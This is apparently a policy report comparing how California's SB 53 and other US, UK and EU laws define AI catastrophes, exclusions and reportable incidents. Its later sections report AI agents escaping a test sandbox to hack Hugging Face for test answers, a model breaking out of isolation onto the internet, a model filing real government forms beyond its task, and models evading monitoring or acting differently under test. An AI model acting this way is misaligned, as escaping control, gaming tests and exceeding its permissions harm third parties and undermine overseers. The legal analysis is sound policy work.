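Under the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, a major disaster is one that the president judges damaging enough to warrant federal help beyond what state and local governments can manage. The test depends on state and local resources, so a flood that overwhelmed Wyoming might not qualify in California. FEMA's regulations add a numerical indicator, which began at $1 of eligible public costs per state resident and rises with consumer prices. The act limits major disasters to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions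 of any cause. For anything else, the president can declare an "emergency", which brings more limited aid.

Nuclear law has the lowest casualty threshold of the group. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, defines an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" as a substantial off-site release of radioactive material or radiation that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial off-site damage. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the damage is substantial if at least five people off the site die or are hospitalized within 30 days with clinical signs of injury, or if total off-site damage reaches $5 million.

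If the commission makes this finding, the company loses some legal defenses, including the argument that it was not at fault, so victims can recover money more easily. The commission has used the term sparingly. In 1980 it concluded that the Three Mile Island accident, the most famous in American nuclear power, did not qualify.

### The UK's five levels

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) grades disasters instead of drawing one line. For each danger, planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and score its impact from 1 to 5. The register gives these example bands:

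| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The bands overlap slightly in the published table. "Casualties" include people who are injured, fall ill or suffer mental harm. Besides deaths, casualties and cost, planners consider essential services, public behavior, the environment, security and international relations when they score a risk.

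SB 53's thresholds fall in the lower middle of this scale. Fifty-one deaths or a loss just over $1 billion would be "moderate", while 51 serious injuries would be only "limited". To be catastrophic by death toll in the UK, a disaster must kill at least 20 times as many people as California requires. The 2026 edition seems to use the same moderate band. Planners rated its new scenarios for cyberattacks on data centers, water companies and police systems as moderate, with up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

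AI has no score of its own in the 2025 register. The UK government lists it among "chronic" risks, long-term pressures such as climate change that erode the economy, security or way of life. It assesses these separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* because, it says, estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting problems. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister Dan Jarvis's reply that the government kept all its scenarios under review, in which he also pointed to the chronic risk work. A fuller copy on Parallel Parliament shows that he mentioned a separate AI risk register at the technology department as well.

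The summary of the next edition's changes in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions no such scenario. Planners now have to show how chronic risks, including AI, make sudden disasters worse, and the guide notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. A poison attack planned with a chatbot would therefore appear in the register as a chemical attack. That suits emergency services, who need the same antidotes either way, but it doesn't show AI developers how much their systems add to the risk.

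### One cyberattack on every scale

Suppose an AI model with no human oversight attacks the computers of several hospitals and a water company in one US state. The attack seriously injures sixty people but kills nobody, and it causes no fire, flood or explosion. It costs $300 million, of which insurers cover $180 million.

| Scale | Does the attack qualify? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | Yes | 60 serious injuries exceed 50, although $300 million is far below $1 billion |
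| PCS, ordinary catastrophe | Possibly | More than $25 million would have to fall under property policies, across many insurers |
| PCS, cyber catastrophe | No | $180 million in insured losses is below $250 million |
| TRIA, certification | Probably not | Losses exceed $5 million, but the act requires a person who is trying to coerce the public or the government |
| TRIA, federal payment | No | $180 million is below the $200 million yearly trigger |
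| "Catastrophic incident" in federal law | Unclear | "Extraordinary" has no number |
| Stafford Act, major disaster | No | The damage involves no natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion |
| Price-Anderson Act | No | No radiation escapes |
| UK National Risk Register | Probably level 3 of 5 | Level 2 for casualties and level 3 for a cost of just over £200 million |

Only the state AI laws clearly cover the attack, and only because of its 60 injuries. With 45, it would fall outside them, while its place on every other scale would stay about the same. The insurance results depend on how much of the loss was insured, which has little to do with danger. If insurers had covered $260 million of the same $300 million loss, the attack would have counted as a cyber catastrophe. The attack could also fail the terrorism test if the AI acted on its own, because Congress wrote that test for human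 attackers.

If the 60 people had gone to hospital with radiation injuries after a reactor accident, their number would have been 12 times the nuclear commission's casualty figure. This is some evidence that American law can work with a much lower number than 50, though reaching the nuclear figure makes a lawsuit easier and does not create a duty to assess risks in advance.

### What AI law could borrow

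Graded levels would remove the odd cutoff in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts 51 casualties but not 50. A legislature could require a report at one level, an outside audit at the next and a halt at the top. The state laws already do this roughly, since a critical safety incident can involve a single injury.

The UK's wider list of impacts would cover harm that SB 53's property test may miss. A cyberattack that closed a port for two weeks without breaking anything would score for lost working hours and disrupted transport. But planners have to combine several scores into one, and if a law did the same, a company could dispute every weighting in court. Adding one category to SB 53's test, disruption of essential services, would bring most of the benefit with much less to dispute.

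The UK's treatment of likelihood is a better candidate. Planners score the chance that a scenario will happen at least once within five years, or two years if it is malicious, from level 1 (below 0.2 percent) to level 5 (above 25 percent). In the earlier example, one model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 5,000 deaths and the other was almost certain to contribute to exactly 50. If those chances applied over the register's time frame, the first model would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, and the second would score 5 for likelihood and 3 for deaths. A regulator could see both dangers, whereas SB 53's definition excludes the second.

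SB 53's single-incident rule leaves it unclear whether three attacks that each killed 20 people would count as one event if they all came from the same AI-written recipe. Under wording similar to PCS's rule for linked cyber events, they could.

FEMA adjusts its per-resident indicator for inflation, but PCS still uses the $25 million threshold it had in 2005. At 2.5 percent annual inflation, $25 million in 2026 is worth about $15 million in 2005 dollars, so PCS's definition now covers smaller disasters. Inflation will lower the real value of SB 53's $1 billion threshold too. Disasters already exceed that sum fairly often. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites a federal count of 27 disasters in 2024 that each cost the country more than $1 billion, up from 14 in 2018.

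Several of the older systems let one official or body make the final decision. The president declares disasters, and courts cannot review the treasury secretary's decision about an act of terrorism or the nuclear commission's decision about an accident. Under SB 53, the developer judges first, the attorney general may disagree, and a court might decide years later. If one official certified AI catastrophes, everyone would have the same answer sooner.

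However, the official may be slow or have political reasons to say nothing. Treasury certified no attack in the program's first 20 years, and in 2015 Congress ordered it to set a timeline for deciding. A certificate also comes after the event, whereas a developer's duty to assess its models should take effect beforehand. A closer parallel to that duty is the European Commission's power to designate a model as carrying systemic risk before anyone is hurt.

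### Events without loss records

Insurance thresholds work because insurers can count claims, whereas an AI developer has to estimate the harm before it happens. PCS usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after a disaster. It scales up the losses that insurers report, so $1 billion from companies with 80 percent of the market becomes $1.25 billion. For large events it repeats the survey, generally until two surveys in a row give the same total. This took four months for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina.

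Estimates of cyber losses can vary widely even after the event. Carrier Management reported that after the CrowdStrike outage, the insurer Coalition estimated insured losses at $270 million to $960 million, and the analytics firm CyberCube at $400 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube's range includes $1 billion, so if a legal duty had depended on losses reaching that amount, nobody could have said for some time whether it applied.

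Even good historical records can mislead regulators. Verisk notes that its historical data for Turkey contained only earthquakes and floods, yet the first three catastrophes it tracked there after starting the service came from terrorism and hail. A regulator who relied on that data would have prepared for the wrong disasters. Insured losses would be an especially misleading measure of harm from weapons. TRIA does not require insurers to cover nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks, so a poison attack could kill hundreds of people and barely appear in the claims data.

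The UK's method for terrorism and other malicious risks transfers better. Planners assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and turn the result into a percentage. The International AI Safety Report's conditions for an AI system to undermine human control (capabilities, propensity and opportunity) are similar. A developer can test the capabilities and list the systems its model can reach. Propensity is harder to assess because models may behave differently when they are being tested, and informants can't report on a model's intentions as they can on an attacker's. The UK government attaches a confidence rating to each of its scores. A developer could do the same, since an honest range of 10 to 1,000 deaths is more useful to a regulator than a firm claim of 45.

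### The case for a higher or a lower number

OpenAI is the clearest supporter of a high threshold. It sets its own at thousands of casualties, close to what the UK considers a catastrophe. California's committee staff also defended a high number when SB 53's threshold was 100. The worry that a lower threshold would spread attention too thinly is reasonable, because safety teams are small and police and hospitals already deal with attacks that injure 60 people. A company that has to treat each such attack as a catastrophe may have less time for a possible pandemic.

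Supporters of a lower number, mainly the California and New York legislatures that halved their figures, have mostly voted for it without arguing for it. European lawmakers went furthest by setting no casualty figure for systemic risk. The best argument for a lower number is that the listed causes are unusual enough to exclude most incidents by themselves. If a model helped a beginner make a toxin that killed 20 people, that would be new and frightening, and a state would want to know about the danger beforehand. Publishing an assessment costs a company with over $500 million in revenue very little.

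The lower number is easier to justify for disclosure. A developer's forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the difference between 50 and 100 is almost meaningless, and an unnecessary assessment costs little. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would use a low number as a basis for stopping a model, which is harder to justify because a suspension can cost a company billions.

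Raising the figure from 50 to 1,000 would be the wrong fix, because a government should be able to act when a model is almost certain to help kill 60 people. TRIA sets one threshold for recognizing an attack and another for paying out. AI law could likewise keep 50 as the threshold for disclosure and base suspensions on severity and likelihood together. A near-certain 60 deaths and a one percent chance of 6,000 could then both justify a suspension, because the expected number of deaths is about the same.

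## What the definitions exclude

The definitions exclude some dangers for reasons other than the casualty threshold, so lowering the threshold would not cover them. SB 53 has three explicit exclusions, which New York and Illinois copied almost word for word. SB 53 also leaves out smaller models and companies, and any harm whose cause is not on its list. The EU AI Act does not apply to military AI.

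### Information available elsewhere

In the text archived by AGORA, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information a model provides if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This follows from the idea of marginal risk. If a chatbot repeats a library book's account of how a nerve agent affects the body, removing the chatbot makes nobody safer. The exclusion does not apply if a model works out why a particular user's attempt to make the agent keeps failing, because no book contains that answer.

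The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose thirty published papers each describe one step of a method for making a pathogen, and a model selects the papers, orders the steps and writes one usable plan. The developer can argue that every fact in the plan was already public. That argument should fail, because thirty papers that only a specialist could find and connect are not a "substantially similar form" of a finished plan. Accepting it would also defeat the weapons clause, which legislative staff defended by arguing that a frontier model can combine scattered information.

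The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, describes a borderline case from a classroom exercise at MIT. Students tested whether chatbots could help people without special training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them, and identified DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exclusion would cover the pathogens' names, which are in any textbook, but probably not all of this information together, unless someone had already published something similar. The exercise took place only on paper, so it is better evidence of how quickly a model gathers information than of whether a beginner could use it.

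Without the words "other than a foundation model", the exclusion would cover a recipe from any chatbot once another chatbot had given it out. But if someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, the forum literally counts as a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion would grow with each such post. A court could avoid this by treating the model as the true source. The act also doesn't specify whether a paywalled journal or a hidden criminal forum is "publicly accessible".

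The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help the developer of an agent that orders the materials or runs the laboratory equipment.

### Lawful federal activity

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" is partly redundant, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. If a military unit lawfully uses a frontier model to disable an enemy's air defenses and 80 soldiers die, the deaths do not count. The exclusion does not apply if an official uses the same model to break into a hospital chain for private gain, because that is unlawful.

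The word "lawful" is hard for a developer to apply. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a military strike was legal, but the developer has to assess the risk beforehand and may know little about a classified use. A company will probably assume that its government customers obey the law.

It is also unclear when a danger comes "from" federal activity. Suppose a model escapes during a lawful test at a national laboratory and causes $2 billion in damage to private companies. The test was federal activity, but the developer had built and supplied a model that could escape. The better view is that this risk still counts, because otherwise a developer could ignore the risk of escape whenever its customer was a federal agency.

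The exclusion does not cover other governments. If a state police force or an allied army used the same model in the same way, the model's developer would have to count the risk.

Under a separate clause at the end of SB 53, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbade a company to reveal anything about a classified model would therefore override the duty to publish a summary of its risks, but a contract with no terms on disclosure would not.

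### Harm in combination with other software

The remaining written exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. It mostly repeats the definition's requirement of a material contribution. It is probably meant to reassure developers that they won't be held responsible for everything that happens on a computer running their model.

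For example, a model might escape onto a power company's server and sit idle while an unrelated virus shuts down the plant. The harm does not count because the model did not contribute to it. It would count if the model had given the virus a password it needed.

AI agents make the test harder to apply, because an agent is a model working through other software. An agent might attack a bank using only publicly available hacking tools. The tools do the damage, but the model chooses the target and each tool, which should count as a material contribution. Responsibility is harder to assign when ten models from ten companies each do a small part of one attack. Each developer could treat the other nine models as "other software" and call its own model's part immaterial. SB 53 has no rule for adding those parts together.

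### Smaller models and companies

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered every foundation model of a company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The company would have had to explain how it decided that any smaller models were safe enough to leave out of its safety plan. By September, the bill covered only models above the threshold. A company that now trains a smaller model to imitate its largest one can argue that the smaller model falls outside its framework, even if it is nearly as capable.

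When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models could become "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. The September analysis describes a 2022 experiment that supports him, in which researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In six hours it produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known agents. The system only designed them, and making them would be much harder. SB 53 would not cover such a system at any size, because it applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and suit many tasks. The EU's systemic risk rules would also exclude it, since they apply only to general-purpose models.

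SB 53 also leaves out companies that modify other developers' models, unless they use more than 10^26 computing operations of their own. A startup could download an open-weight frontier model, remove its safeguards with a small amount of extra training, and have no duties under the act. The company that trained the original model would still have to consider what people might do with it.

The legislature recognized that these limits could become dangerous, finding that smaller or less advanced developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The July text would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if that happened. The enacted version drops this duty and only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

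The revenue threshold rose from $100 million in a July proposal to $500 million in the final act. A frontier developer below it must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but no assessment of catastrophic risk. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a framework until 2028.

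The first version of New York's RAISE Act also excluded models that cost $100 million or less in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law dropped this exclusion and is broader in that respect.

### Universities and governments

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. The exemption for academic research would not cover a company that a professor founded to sell access to a frontier model she had trained for a study.

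Without New York's exemption for universities, a large university that trained a frontier model could count as a large developer and owe the full set of duties, because large universities take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, hospitals and grants. Few universities could afford to train such a model, however. SB 53 and the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly have no such exemption. New York's does not cover universities outside the state, although the act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York.

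New York and Illinois both apply their laws only to a "person", which they define as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. A government agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law. Whether the laws cover a company owned by a foreign government is less clear. Both definitions list corporations, but the company could argue that it isn't nongovernmental and so isn't covered. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person", and courts often hesitate to apply such a general word to governments.

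### Military uses in the EU

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for military AI. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Unlike California's exclusion for federal activity, it does not require the use to be lawful.

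The military exclusion applies only to AI systems used "exclusively" for military purposes. A targeting system that a company builds for an army and sells to nobody else is outside the Act. If the company adapts the system to help police watch crowds, the Act applies to that use. A general-purpose model that a developer sells to both the public and a defense ministry is also covered. The developer of a model trained only for the ministry would probably have no duties under the Act.

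The Act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, a broader exemption than New York's because it is not limited to universities.

These limits leave military AI almost entirely outside the definitions of catastrophe, since the summit declarations do not cover it either. An autonomous weapon could kill thousands of civilians by mistake without counting as a systemic risk under EU law.

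### Harms that no listed cause reaches

The September committee analysis discusses at length several dangers that SB 53 leaves out, including political manipulation, bias, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. The staff noted that some of these harms, such as bias and job losses, have already happened. They described other dangers, including loss of control, which the law does cover, as "less-established".

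| Harm | SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Not covered, unless an unsupervised model cheats people out of property | Covered, and signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess it |
| Discrimination | Not covered | Can qualify, but signatories need not always assess it in full |
| Job loss | Not covered | Arguably covered, as harm to the labor market and society |
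| Many small harms | Not covered, unless they form a single incident | Can qualify if the most advanced models make them worse |
| Concentration of power | Not covered | Arguably covered, as harm to society |

The staff's example of manipulation is a secret experiment on Reddit in which researchers used chatbots posing as real people to change users' minds. One chatbot claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. If a model did this to millions of voters before an election, SB 53 would not apply, because nobody would die and changing a vote is not theft. If the model persuaded the same people to send it money under false pretenses, that would be a listed crime, but the state would still have to show that one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

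No amount of job loss can meet SB 53's thresholds, because lost wages are not property damage. Job loss fits the EU definition better than wrong medical advice does, because more capable models can replace more workers, which makes the risk specific to advanced models. But it is hard to see how a developer could meet its duty to mitigate job loss without making its model less useful.

Neither the state laws nor the EU rules are well suited to concentration of power. The state laws cover models that misbehave and people who misuse them, but a company could gain too much power with a model that worked exactly as its owners wanted. The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include that danger, but the company whose power was in question would be the first to assess the risk.

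### Whether the narrowing was worth it

Supporters of a narrow definition argue that it wins votes and keeps companies focused on the worst cases. Leaving a harm out of SB 53 doesn't make it legal. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. A safety team that also had to cover those subjects would have less time for the risk of biological weapons. These are good reasons to leave discrimination to other laws, but weaker reasons to leave out political manipulation and concentrated power, which fewer laws cover.

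The evidence on whether the exclusions won votes is mixed. In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee passed a broader SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. Lawmakers then added the exclusions and other limits to answer opponents' objections. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further, though legislative staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Governor Newsom vetoed the broad SB 1047 and signed the narrow SB 53, but his veto message criticized the earlier bill for overlooking smaller models and the settings in which people use AI. SB 53 does no better on either point, so dropping SB 1047's heavy penalties and its ban on releasing dangerous models probably did more to win his signature than the exclusions did.

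Critics can answer that the exclusions cover some of the most likely routes to disaster. The written exclusions cause few problems, apart from the uncertainty about combined public information. The worst gap is that the list of causes no longer covers a model that only helps people carry out a cyberattack. Criminals already use AI as a tool, and they usually want to control what it does. If a gang closely supervises a model as it shuts down a hospital network, and 60 patients die, the attack falls outside the definition, but it would fall within it if the gang left the model to work alone. Restoring the words "or assist in" from the July text would remove this difference, and the thresholds would still exclude ordinary hacking.

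## Whether harm must happen first: clauses on autonomous models and lost control

Two of the causes on SB 53's list concern a model acting without human control. In the wording the California State Assembly analyzed, one is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The other is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

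Both clauses describe a risk, so a large developer has to consider them before any harm occurs. With one narrow exception, however, a company must report a loss of control over a model to the state only after someone has died or been injured. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

### Acting alone and getting away

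Much of the first clause depends on the word "meaningful". Suppose an engineer reads an agent's activity log every morning. If the agent steals money from a bank at midnight, she will read about it too late to stop it, so a court would probably not call her oversight meaningful. Her oversight is more likely to count if she has to approve each command before the agent runs it, unless she approves 500 an hour without reading them. To show that it supervised the model, a careless company would also have to admit that its staff saw the crime happen.

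The comparison with a human criminal lets a court avoid asking whether a model can intend anything. This works well enough for theft but less well for murder, because murder differs from an accidental killing in the killer's state of mind, and the court would have to invent one for the model.

SB 1047's clause was broader than SB 53's. It covered a model acting with limited human oversight whose conduct matched any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A model that recklessly caused a train crash could have met that test if enough people died. Under SB 53, the crash would count only if it came from a cyberattack or amounted to one of the four listed crimes.

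Evasion need not involve a crime, but the model itself must do the evading. If a thief copies the weights, the model leaves its developer's control but has not evaded anyone. Because the clause refers to the developer *or* the user, a model that copied itself to an outside server on a customer's instructions would probably count as evading the developer's control, even though the customer was in full control of it.

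SB 53 also applies these clauses to a company's internal use of its models. A large developer's framework must cover the danger that a model gets around oversight while the company's own staff are using it, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. This part of the law is the best suited to catching a problem early, but it has gaps. The act does not define internal use, so a developer could argue that testing an unfinished model counts as development rather than use. The developer also has to summarize only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) points out that if a duty arises only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

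### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
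- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior

The first three items require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could help design pathogens, the developer would have no incident to report under the first item until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not help, because it requires faster reporting of critical safety incidents but does not change which events count as one.

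The second item adds little to what a government would already know. An event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people will be in the news well before the 15 days are up, although the report might reveal that a model was involved.

The three laws do not define "loss of control", the term used in the third item. Their definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading the control", and courts often assume that lawmakers who change their words mean something different. A single injury, even a minor one, is enough for the third item to apply. A developer might have to file a report if a model ignored a command to stop and a machine it was running bruised one worker, but would have nothing to report under this item if a model ignored every command for a month and hurt nobody. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which names three abilities that people must keep, the second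 case would be the more worrying one.

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both required developers to report "safety incidents" even if nobody had been injured. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Each counted only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped this definition in March 2026, when it rewrote its law to match California's.

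### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an environment without internet access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that the models began trying to get out around July 9. They reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and attacked it between July 11 and 13. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19 and announced it on July 21.

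Covino and colleagues call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own. The models had escaped their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, so the incident involved two of the causes California lists. But the harm fell short of the required scale, because nobody was hurt and no known loss came near $1 billion.

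That rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident and leaves the one about deception. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the answer would be the same under all three laws. Arnold and Llerena find each part of the deception clause open to argument.

**Deception.** The clause requires deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. On another view, they simply used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, but that misled Hugging Face, and bypassing OpenAI's restrictions is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. False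 entries in OpenAI's monitoring records would be much clearer evidence.

The breach happened during an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. The exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

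The exception better fits a test that Anthropic ran in April 2026. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send back a message. The model did both, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The exception would cover the breakout, since the researcher had asked for it, but perhaps not the internet access. Some such exception is sensible, because a company that had to file a report whenever it deliberately provoked bad behavior would have a reason to stop looking for it.

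Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest part of the clause to satisfy. Better hacking skills do raise the danger, but so do most improvements in AI, and an intrusion that injured nobody and cost little is a long way from mass casualties. The counterargument is that the incident revealed a combination of abilities that could do far more damage if the target were a hospital network. Whether the increase is "material" also depends on the baseline, which the clause does not specify. Almost every new model might qualify when compared with the previous generation, so it seems closer to the purpose of an incident report to compare the risk with what the company believed the day before, in which case only a surprise would qualify.

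A report is required only if all three elements are present. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of being present, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be about 22 percent. OpenAI would also have had to investigate to find out whether it had to report, although reports are meant to prompt investigations.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the state did not think the breach met SB 53's reporting threshold. That official reading settled the matter in practice, though no court has ruled on it. The old "safety incident" wording would have removed much of the doubt, because OpenAI's agents plainly did something no user had asked for and its controls had failed badly. OpenAI could still have disputed the increased risk, which was the hardest element to establish.

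OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Once a report is due, the EU's Code of Practice asks for far more information than the three state laws, which require little more than a date and a short summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the Code asks for: a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. GovAI notes, however, that even the EU does not require an independent investigation.

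### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stricter law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported the request on August 24. OpenAI wanted the act to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Engadget describes this as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047, not SB 53.

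The proposal fits the Hugging Face breach closely and may be too narrow as a result. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department did not process any of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. OpenAI's wording would not cover this incident, because the model bypassed no security and took no secrets, and SB 53 as it stands would not cover it either. The passage that Engadget quotes also calls for monitoring but does not mention reporting, so a company could monitor its models carefully without disclosing the results.

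Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that more work remained. He described the compromise as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. By September, Pho reported, he was saying Newsom should have kept the earlier bill. On September 4 he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling the breach a "warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, because events might move faster than legislation.

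In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the critical safety incidents that companies must report, so that the definition would include the recent ones. A definition drafted from recent cases would cover those cases, but a useful one also has to anticipate future incidents, which may look quite different. The agencies' recommendations came out on November 18. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), called for wider incident reporting but did not specify which incidents.

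The recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, making California's faster than New York's and Illinois's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A shorter deadline matters much less than a wider definition. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach two or three days after finding evidence of it, almost two weeks before California's current deadline would have expired, but the state had no right to a report. Lawmakers could not propose bills to carry out the recommendations until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

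The Carnegie Endowment's group published its report on carrying out SB 53 eight days before the state's recommendations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure that companies report "sufficient information on serious incidents", and they list how to sort that information among the early decisions that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. They expect incidents like the recent ones to become more frequent and more serious. They defend SB 53 as a source of evidence, but that is hard to reconcile with a reporting duty that mostly begins after an injury, when the harm has already happened.

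Meanwhile, the attorney general has had to get his evidence by other means. On November 16, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

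The federal government has asked AI developers to report incidents, but no federal law requires them to. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies then published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

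### Earlier reports and what they would cost

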